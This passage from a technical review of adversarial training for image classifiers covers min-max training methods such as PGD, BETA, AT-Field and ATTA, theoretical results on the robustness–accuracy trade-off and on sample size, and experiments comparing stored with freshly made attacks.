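2. Compute the parameter gradients g₁, …, g_M, one for each set of attacks on the batch.
3. Choose non-negative weights α₁, …, α_M that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient α₁g₁ + … + α_M g_M as short as possible.
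4. Normalise the combined gradient to length 1 and move the parameters against it.

In the two-parameter example, the gradients are (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Weighting them equally gives (0, 1), so a descent step lowers b and leaves a unchanged. The method relies on a more general form of the theorem, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states for convex losses. The possible gradients at a kink are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied maximisers. The shortest of these averages points opposite to the direction of steepest descent.

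At ordinary learning rates, near ties cause the same trouble as exact ties. If a starts at 0.01 in the example above, there is a single worst change, yet a step with η = 0.1 raises the robust loss from 0.03 to 0.77. Near ties seem to be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many different attacks with similar losses when they restarted PGD, and Cevher's plots show the same pattern.

Min-max training can also push a model towards weights at which different perturbations give the same loss. Suppose one pixel is on average 2 brightness levels above the midpoint in one class and 2 below it in the other, and an attacker can change it by up to ε = 8 levels. The attacker can reverse the difference between the classes, so for a linear model that sees only this pixel, the robust loss is lowest when the weight is exactly zero, and every change to the pixel then gives the same loss.

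The counterexample removes a proof that min-max training makes progress at every step, but it has had little effect on practice and has not given developers a better default method. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales a layer's values across each batch), Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD still did better in networks with batch normalisation and ReLU, the usual activation function, which has a kink at zero, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. DDi also takes about M times as much computation for the attacks.

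*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts DDi to text classifiers and warns that some adversarial training methods for text leave a model's confidence badly out of line with its accuracy. This mismatch disrupts the search for attacks and can produce illusory robustness gains of up to threefold. Rescaling the model's scores before attacking it reveals that the gains are false, so tests of a new update rule for text models should include that step.

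### Highest loss is not always an error

Developers mostly want to reduce errors, but an error count gives no gradient to follow, so they train on cross-entropy instead. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for training the model but not for choosing the attack. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error because it is at least 1 whenever the model is wrong. Training lowers this bound, which limits how many errors there can be. An attack that raises it may not cause an error, because the bound can rise while the prediction stays correct.

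Cevher gives an example with four labels, of which the first is correct. One change to an image produces the probabilities 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The model still picks the correct label, and the cross-entropy is 1.35. Another change produces 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, so the model picks the second label, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would return the first change and miss the one that causes the error.

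This cannot happen with two labels, because a higher loss always means a lower score for the correct label relative to the other one. With ten labels, it can happen only when the highest loss for an image is between 0.69 and 2.30. If the loss is below 0.69 (ln 2), the correct label has a probability above one half, so the model is right. If it is above 2.30 (ln 10), that probability is below one tenth, so another label must have a higher one. The highest losses for robust models often fall between these limits. For the five CIFAR-10 images that Mądry and colleagues plotted, attacks on the PGD-trained network reached losses of at most about 2.5, while attacks on the ordinary network reached losses in the tens.

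Robey and colleagues propose to give the attacker and the model different objectives. The attacker maximises the negative margin, the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one:

δ* = the change in S with the highest value of max over j ≠ y of [ f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) ]

Here f_j is the network's raw score for label j. If the highest value is positive, δ* causes an error. If it is zero or below, no perturbation in the set causes one, provided the search found the true maximum. The model then minimises cross-entropy at x + δ*. This game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is not exactly the other's loss, because the two players optimise different quantities.

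Their attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong label and keeps the result with the largest negative margin. With ten labels and ten steps, this takes about 91 forward-backward passes per example, compared with 11 for PGD. They compared training on BETA attacks with PGD and TRADES on CIFAR-10. Below, "best" is the saved model that did best on held-out data, "final" is the model at the end of training, and APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD from AutoAttack.

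| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

BETA training avoided most of the late decline known as robust overfitting, which Robey and colleagues blame on the attacker's use of cross-entropy. The size of the benefit is unclear because the PGD-trained model's late decline was 6.5 points under 40-step PGD but only 1.7 under APGD, normally the stronger attack. Developers who keep the best saved version of a model get about the same robust accuracy from ordinary PGD as from BETA, with much less computation, although BETA had somewhat higher clean accuracy.

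The objection matters more for testing. With 30 steps, BETA came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's result on each of nine leading CIFAR-10 models. But a version of APGD that targets individual wrong labels, which is already part of AutoAttack, did as well or slightly better with the same number of steps. Developers who use AutoAttack therefore already get most of the new objective's benefit.

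### Updates that undo each other

Min-max training also processes its examples in batches, and an update that helps one batch can harm another. *AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game in which each training example is a player whose objective is to lower the loss of its own batch. Gradient descent can work towards a minimum of the loss shared by examples in the same batch, but because the loss differs between batches, successive updates can push the parameters back and forth.

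A model with one parameter is enough to show the cycle. Let one batch have the loss (θ − 1)² and the other (θ + 1)². With both in a single batch, gradient descent settles at θ = 0. With alternating updates and a learning rate of 0.1, θ ends up jumping between 0.11 and −0.11.

Xu and colleagues argue that conflicts arise when two examples from different batches have different labels but look similar to the network. The network gives them nearly the same probabilities, so raising the probability of one label tends to lower that of the other. Clean images with different labels seldom look alike to the network, but an attack makes an image resemble another class, so adversarial training should produce more conflicts.

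Their proofs approximate the loss as linear over a single update. They show that neighbouring updates can conflict, which is much weaker than showing that a full training run fails to settle. Ordinary training has conflicting batches too, and lowering the learning rate shrinks the cycles. At a learning rate of 0.01, the jumps in the example above are only between 0.01 and −0.01.

Longer cycles can occur if the model trains fully on one set of attacks before new attacks are made. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, even for linear models, alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge. For example, if the weak pixel described above has a positive weight, the attack turns a difference of +2 and −2 between the classes into −6 and +6. A model trained fully on those images learns a negative weight. The next attack turns the difference into +10 and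 −10, and training on it makes the weight positive again. Making fresh attacks before every small update keeps the weight close to zero.

AT-Field is designed to put conflicting examples into the same update. Every 100 steps, it stores the network's features for all the clean training images. For each attacked image, it finds the clean image with the most similar features and adds that image's loss with a weight of 0.1. The theory requires the two images to have different labels, but the matching rule does not enforce this.

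The gains are small. On CIFAR-10, adding AT-Field to TDAT, a single-step training method, raised clean accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.4%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.6% to 26.5%. Training took 20–50% more computation. Replacing the most similar image with a random one removed the benefit on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the matching helps. AT-Field is an optional refinement for developers, since standard min-max training reaches nearly the same robust accuracy.

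## Theory: why robustness can cost clean accuracy and need more data

Min-max training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images, by about eight points for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Theorists have two main explanations. One is that the data contain patterns that help on clean inputs but that an attacker can reverse, so a robust model can't rely on them, however much data it is trained on. The other is that a model could be both accurate and robust, but the training set is too small for training to find it, in which case more data would remove the drop in accuracy.

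### Accurate features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the first explanation is provably right. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- x₂ to x_{d+1} each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

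Suppose p is 0.95, d is 3,072 and η is 3/√d, or about 0.054. Each weak feature alone predicts the right label only 52% of the time, but their average does so 99.9% of the time because the noise cancels out.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, about 0.108. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, so their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.108 cannot turn +1 into −1.

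The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − t, then robust accuracy is at most

t · p / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has t = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%, the figure usually quoted. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier that uses only x₁ achieves. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the limit by 19 points.

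The 19% also follows from a short argument. On clean data, x₁ is wrong 5% of the time, and the weak features then nearly always conflict with it. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those cases. The attacker can create the same kind of conflict on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, so it again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, which now gives the wrong answer. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most one fifth of 95%, or 19%.

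More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The choice of training examples does matter. For slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 4/√d), Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while min-max training gives 95% for both. Min-max training sets the weights on the weak features to zero, as with the weak pixel in the previous section. Adding random noise to the training examples would not do this, because the noise mostly cancels out across the weak features. The model would keep relying on those features, so it would keep its clean accuracy but remain vulnerable to attack.

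In their experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell as the attack used in training got stronger. It was 92.2% with ordinary training, 89.6% with an ε of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, 86.5% with 4 and 79.6% with 8. Mixing in clean images at ε = 8 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%. These results fit the theorem, but other explanations predict them too.

Another experiment supports this more directly. In a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. When Tsipras and colleagues removed the weak pixels and used ordinary training on a few strong ones, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Directly sampled data can therefore be enough if someone first removes the features that an attacker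 can reverse. This is easy when each pixel is a feature, but much harder in a deep network, which builds its own features.

### Why robust accuracy can need more examples

In the second explanation, a robust and accurate classifier exists but is harder to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ\* and −θ\*. The vector θ\* has length √d, so a typical coordinate is about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4).

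A single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier's weights are the example multiplied by its label. If d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ\* is +1 or −1, the score in favour of the correct label on a new example averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. That average is almost four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

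The noise in the weights matters much more against an attacker. An attacker who changes each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes up most of that sum here. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200 points, and robust accuracy falls to about one half. Averaging several examples reduces the noise, and three examples bring robust accuracy back to about 99%. But if d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example is still enough for clean accuracy, while 99% robust accuracy requires nearly 120 examples.

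In general, averaging a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy, for ε up to 1/4 and above a threshold below which one example is enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples (times a constant), the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof has four steps:

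1. Draw the coordinates of θ\* at random from a standard normal distribution. After n training examples, the best available estimate of θ\* is some vector z, with uncertainty around it.
2. As far as anyone can tell from the training data, a new positive example comes from a cloud centred at z, and a new negative example from an equally wide cloud centred at −z.
3. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both clouds are then centred at zero.
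4. The two classes now look identical, so any classifier gets half of the examples wrong on average.

The number of examples in the theorem follows from the size of z. Its coordinates have a standard deviation of √(n / (σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The largest coordinate stays below ε until n reaches roughly ε²σ² / (2 log d). Because σ² is proportional to √d, this threshold scales as ε²√d / log d, as in the theorem.

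The attacker in this proof defeats every algorithm with one fixed change per class, computed from the training data without searching against the classifier. The need for more data therefore comes from the task, and applies equally to models trained on sampled examples and those trained by min-max selection. With unlimited data the problem disappears, because a classifier with weights θ\* is both accurate and robust. The theorem supports the finite-data explanation for low robust accuracy, but does not address whether robustness permanently lowers clean accuracy.

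The result depends heavily on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples for robustness. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any attack with ε below 1, and then one example is enough. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

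CIFAR-10 shows signs of a data shortage. A PGD-trained network classified nearly every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, even though its clean test accuracy was about 87%. Still, the theorems are far removed from this evidence. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal results rely on simple artificial distributions like those above.

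### Are image classes far enough apart?

In the Tsipras task, accuracy and robustness conflict only if the attacker can make the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image classes do not overlap in this way. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, measured by the largest difference in any single pixel value. An attacker with a radius below r then cannot move an image halfway to any image of another class.

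If a distribution is r-separated, meaning that its classes are at least 2r apart, there is provably a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. One such classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others.

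To see whether real images meet this condition, Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between training images with different labels. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance, divided by ε |
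|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The last column has to be above 1, and it is for all four datasets once a few duplicated or very noisy images are left out. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They add that the two classes in the Tsipras distribution are not separated, because normal distributions have no outer limit and so overlap.

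The measurements are weaker evidence than they look because they cover only a sample, while the theorem's condition applies to the whole distribution. Consider a sample of 50,000 examples from the Tsipras task with 3,072 weak features. These features are noisy, and there are so many that two examples nearly always differ a lot in at least one. By a rough calculation, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the attack radius. For CIFAR-10 the same ratio is about 7. The Tsipras data would therefore pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though no classifier for that task can be both 99% accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about the distribution assumes the samples represent it well.

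Human vision is arguably better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since people recognise objects well even when the pixels change slightly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. On that view, human performance shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can have the highest accuracy.

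Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists but cannot be learned from the data, even though a simple algorithm always learns a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues has a similar limitation, because applying it requires knowing every possible member of each class.

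Their own experiments point to poor generalisation from the training set. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, and the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was about 50 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps. With TRADES on SVHN, it recovered part of the lost clean accuracy, raising it from 91.9% to 94.1%, and raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy stayed at about 85%, compared with 94% for ordinary training.

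### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Schmidt's theorem explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, shows how a shortage of data can also lower clean accuracy, even when every added example is labelled correctly and the true function is perfectly robust.

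In their example, the correct output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights (1, 0, 1) and no noise. The only training example is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to (½, ½, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong.

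Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. It rises because the learner has spread its correction over both weights, and an error in the second weight adds nine times as much to the expected squared error as an equal error in the first. Another example that distinguished the two weights would remove the error.

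This argument applies to both direct sampling and min-max selection, because a random change can raise clean error in the same way as a loss-maximising one. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how much of the drop in image models' clean accuracy it accounts for.

The two explanations imply different effects from larger training sets, but experimental results are mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew.

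Both could be right. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models the gap first widens with more data and only later shrinks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that the gap grows and then disappears when the attacker makes small changes, but never closes when the changes are large enough to alter the true answer. The two experiments may have covered different parts of such a curve. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so any claim about unlimited data is an extrapolation.

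If a shortage of data is the cause, unlabelled data can help. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that robustness partly means giving the same answer before and after an input is changed, which a developer can check without knowing the correct label. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels extra inputs and a second model trains robustly on all the data. For linear regression without noise, they proved that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, but experiments on image models also show gains with a finite amount.

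*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a third possible explanation, proposed by Nakkiran, that the models are too simple to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, even if one exists. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images.

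### New results on sample size and unlimited data

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) prove that robust learning, like ordinary learning, needs only a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of the class of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The best earlier bound for robust learning could be exponential in the VC dimension. The new guarantees hold for every data distribution and any perturbation set.

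This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has a VC dimension of about 10,000, so a guarantee for all distributions requires at least thousands of examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian task requires far fewer: one example is enough for clean accuracy, and a small multiple of √10,000 = 100 is enough for robust accuracy. Robust learning can therefore require many more examples than standard learning on an easy distribution, but no more on the hardest one.

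The new guarantee does not apply to standard adversarial training. Montasser and others showed in 2019 that even an ideal version, which finds the model with the fewest errors under attack on the training set, can fail on some very simple classes of models. Each trained model may have a weak point near almost every new input, but different models tend to have different ones. Montasser therefore trains many robust models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote, so an attacker has to find a single change that makes most of them misclassify the input.

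Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for a similar vote, in which each model trains on a random half of the examples. If a model is wrong anywhere in an example's perturbation set, its half cannot have included that example, since ideal training would have fixed the error. A model that errs near many examples must therefore have trained on a half that excluded all of them, and few random halves exclude that many. The VC dimension limits how many different patterns of error are possible. Together these facts show that if each example is left out in turn, the number of examples on which the vote fails is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large the dataset is.

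The method's drawback is the number of models it needs. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that makes too few training runs can have robust error above 20% no matter how many examples it has. The required number of runs can be exponential in the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-sized images, his method would use on the order of 3,000 models, and each would need an exact solution to a problem that PGD training only approximates. For developers, the result is mainly a reason to test small ensembles of robust models.

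These guarantees also don't rule out a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy, because they compare the learned model with the most robust one available. In the Tsipras task, that model has 95% clean accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a similar permanent loss of clean accuracy can occur in simplified transformers that classify a new input from labelled examples supplied with it. With unlimited data, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy in some cases and none in others, so whether more data can remove the loss depends on the task.

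## Experiments: attacks stored in advance against attacks made afresh

An attack made against one version of a model can go stale, meaning that it stops working on a later version. The attack moves an input across the boundary between two labels, and further training then moves the boundary. The stored input may end up back on the correct side, where the model has little left to learn from it, while the new boundary has weak points that no stored attack reaches. How quickly attacks go stale depends on how far the boundary moves. Some last well, such as the stored prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a language model reads) that still worked on another model in experiments covered later.

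Training on stale attacks can also make a model easier to fool. In the weak-pixel example from the theory section, a linear model trained fully on one set of attacks gave the pixel a negative weight because the stored changes had become a clue to the label. An attacker could exploit this by pushing the pixel the other way. Keeping the clean images in the training set does not prevent this if stored attacks far outnumber them. With ten stored copies for every clean image, the pixel's average in the brighter class is (2 − 60)/11, or about −5.3, so the weight is still negative.

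### A test on census records

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank compared stored and fresh attacks on Adult Income, a set of 45,222 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can change each of six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to ε standard deviations, but not categories such as occupation.

The experiments used a linear model (logistic regression) and a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The stored-attack versions trained on the mixture described earlier, clean records plus ten PGD copies made against a frozen model. The fresh-attack versions trained on PGD attacks against the current model. The table gives each finished model's balanced accuracy under ten-step PGD attacks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else,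 so a model that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% on clean data.

| Model | Training | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | ordinary | 76.45% | 73.08% | 68.82% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | stored attacks | 69.56% | 54.98% | 40.38% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression | fresh attacks | 74.02% | 73.28% | 72.54% | 71.88% |
| Small network | ordinary | 78.27% | 73.77% | 68.58% | 62.75% |
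| Small network | stored attacks | 78.61% | 34.12% | 13.17% | 4.45% |
| Small network | fresh attacks | 77.53% | 76.61% | 75.55% | 74.20% |

Under attack, the models trained on stored attacks did much worse than models with no adversarial training. The small network trained on stored attacks had the highest clean accuracy of the three small networks, but at ε = 0.3, attacks overturned 93.6% of its correct predictions, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary network and 3.3% for the one trained on fresh attacks.

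The reversible clue in the pixel example is a plausible explanation, but Rivas and Frank did not test it. In logistic regression, the pixel-style gradient has the same signs for every record in a class, so an attack shifts each field in one direction for all high earners and in the opposite direction for everyone else. FGSM and PGD had identical effects on the ordinary logistic model, which is consistent with this. A network with a hidden layer can also learn to treat altered and clean records differently, which might be how it kept its accuracy on clean records.

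Training on fresh attacks helped little when the test attack was weak. At ε = 0.1, it raised the balanced accuracy of logistic regression by only 0.2 points over ordinary training, because the loss of clean accuracy nearly cancelled the gain in robustness. The training attack had a nominal limit of 0.3, but it took only ten steps of 0.01 from the clean record, so it could move a field by at most 0.1.

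This was a side experiment on one dataset. The stored-attack figures are averages with no measure of variation between runs, and the paper does not give the strength of the stored attacks. One version trained on a mixture of clean and attacked records and the other only on attacked ones, so the age of the attacks was not the only difference between them. A gap of up to 70 points is unlikely to disappear under a better design, but a different stored set, with fewer copies or with attacks made on several models, might do much less harm.

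### When the ranking depends on the test

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a very different kind of model. Fuzzy ARTMAP, a 1992 model, learns from a stream of examples without revisiting old ones. It divides the input space into box-shaped categories, each with one label. A new input goes to the category that fits it best, and training either adjusts that category or creates a new one. Ordinary gradient attacks work poorly because picking the best fit is not a smooth operation, so Cairns and colleagues gave PGD a smoothed loss that takes all the categories into account.

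The stored-attack method trained the model on all the clean images, attacked the resulting model, and then trained it on those attacks. The fresh-attack method trained the model on one clean image, attacked the current model, trained it on the attacked image, and then moved to the next image. Each method also had an "errors only" version, which skipped any attack that did not cause a misclassification.

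The table gives average accuracy under attacks with full access to the finished model, for radii from 0.05 to 0.35 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. It counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. USPS contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and EMNIST-Letters handwritten letters.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Stored attacks | Fresh attacks | Stored, errors only | Fresh, errors only |
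|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 21.7% | 12.6% | 25.9% | 25.4% | 24.7% |
| MNIST | 61.5% | 14.8% | 51.2% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 14.9% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 34.8% |
| EMNIST-Letters | 37.1% | 13.0% | 26.9% | 27.2% | 25.8% |

Under full access, training on all the stored attacks was worse than no defence on every dataset. But when the test attacks were transferred from a separately trained convolutional network, it had the highest average accuracy of the study's seven methods on two datasets. On USPS it reached 63.8%, compared with 57.3% for fresh attacks and 48.4% for no defence, so a developer who tested only with transferred attacks there would have chosen the method that did worst under full access. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 82.1%, compared with 79.9% for fresh attacks and 79.8% for no defence. Even under transferred attacks, it was slightly worse than no defence on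 MNIST and much worse on EMNIST-Letters.

Cairns and colleagues attribute the damage to staleness. They say the model learns patterns that attacks on different models share, without becoming robust to attacks on itself. The errors-only results suggest that staleness is only part of the problem. The stored attacks in those experiments also came from a fixed earlier model, yet they worked about as well as fresh attacks under the same rule on all four datasets. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from training on stored attacks that cause no error.

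Fuzzy ARTMAP's learning method suggests how this could happen. When the model absorbs an attacked image into an existing category, the category's box expands and can overlap boxes with other labels. In a separate USPS experiment with fresh attacks, average accuracy was 15.9% when the model absorbed most of the attacked images and 26.2% when it made a new category for each. Deep networks have no such boxes, so this mechanism may not apply to them.

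Training on fresh attacks alone beat the undefended model on only two of the four datasets. The one method that beat it on all four used fresh attacks, skipped those that caused no error, and moved from small radii to larger ones. Its averages were 28.2% on USPS, 64.5% on MNIST, 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 39.8% on EMNIST-Letters.

### Mixing in attacks on other models

Stored attacks can be useful when a model has learned to weaken the attacks made against it. Tramèr and colleagues developed ensemble adversarial training for this reason. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the model in training or one of a few frozen models to attack, and replaces half of the images with attacked versions. The attack takes a single step towards the label to which the attacked model assigns the lowest probability, with ε equal to 16 on a 256-level scale.

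They tested the method on ImageNet with the Inception ResNet v2 network. The last column below gives the highest error rate across 20 transferred attacks, all computed on models not used in training.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under one-step attack with full access | Highest error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step attacks on the current model | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
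| Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training made the network much harder to fool with transferred attacks but slightly reduced its clean accuracy. It also reduced gradient masking. On another network, Inception v3, Tramèr and colleagues measured the ratio of the loss from a one-step attack to the loss from a stronger multi-step attack. The ratio was 19% after ordinary training and 7% after training on the model's own one-step attacks. After ensemble training, it was 13% or 18%, depending on which frozen models were used.

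The share of fresh attacks also mattered. With two frozen models, a third of the attacked batches used fresh attacks on the current Inception v3 network. With one more frozen model, that share fell to a quarter, and the error under one-step attacks with full access to the network rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. The highest error under transferred attacks barely changed, from 34.0% to 33.4%.

Ensemble training did not protect against multi-step attacks with full access to the model. Error rates under these attacks were similar to those of the Inception v3 network trained only on its own one-step attacks, which a two-step attack fooled on 58.3% of images. The method suits settings where attackers cannot inspect the model, such as the first round of a 2017 competition, in which the ensemble-trained network came first of 70 entries with 95.3% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network,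 so attackers could target it directly. In the final round, the defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly changed each image before passing it to that network.

Using attacks from frozen models also saves computation, because a developer can prepare them before training. With one current model and n − 1 frozen ones, only one batch in n needs an extra forward-backward pass. Longer training offsets some of this saving. Inception v3 needed 280 epochs with the ensemble method, compared with 187 for a similar network trained on its own attacks, partly because the batches were smaller.

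### Reusing attacks from the previous epoch

A model changes much less between two neighbouring epochs than over a whole training run. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how well attacks carry over from one epoch to the next. They saved an adversarially trained network after each of the three epochs before the last, attacked these saved versions, and tried the same attacks on the final one. The ratio of the attacks' effect on the final version to their effect on the saved versions was above 0.93, whether measured by the number of errors or by the loss. Both ratios were higher than for attacks made on networks trained separately from different random starts.

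The ATTA method starts each search from the previous epoch's attack. Each epoch adds at least one new gradient step, so the attack can grow stronger even though each search is short. On CIFAR-10, taking one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as a new 12-step search. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a new 35-step search.

Random cropping and flipping can spoil a reused attack, because they move the picture while the stored change stays where it was. ATTA reverses the crop or flip before it stores the change, so that the two line up again in the next epoch. With single-step attacks on CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 42.6% to 51.0%. Dropping the crops and flips altogether gave only 41.6%. Old attacks also become useless early in training, when the network's parameters change rapidly. On CIFAR-10, ATTA therefore discards all stored changes every ten epochs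 and starts again from small random ones.

The table gives results for a large CIFAR-10 network, with robust accuracy measured under 20-step PGD.

| Training loss | Attack in each epoch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10 steps from scratch | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 min |
| Cross-entropy | reused, plus 1 step | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 min |
| Cross-entropy | reused, plus 10 steps | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 min |
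| TRADES | 10 steps from scratch | 84.1% | 56.6% | 2,028 min |
| TRADES | reused, plus 1 step | 85.0% | 54.5% | 199 min |
| TRADES | reused, plus 10 steps | 83.7% | 57.3% | 752 min |

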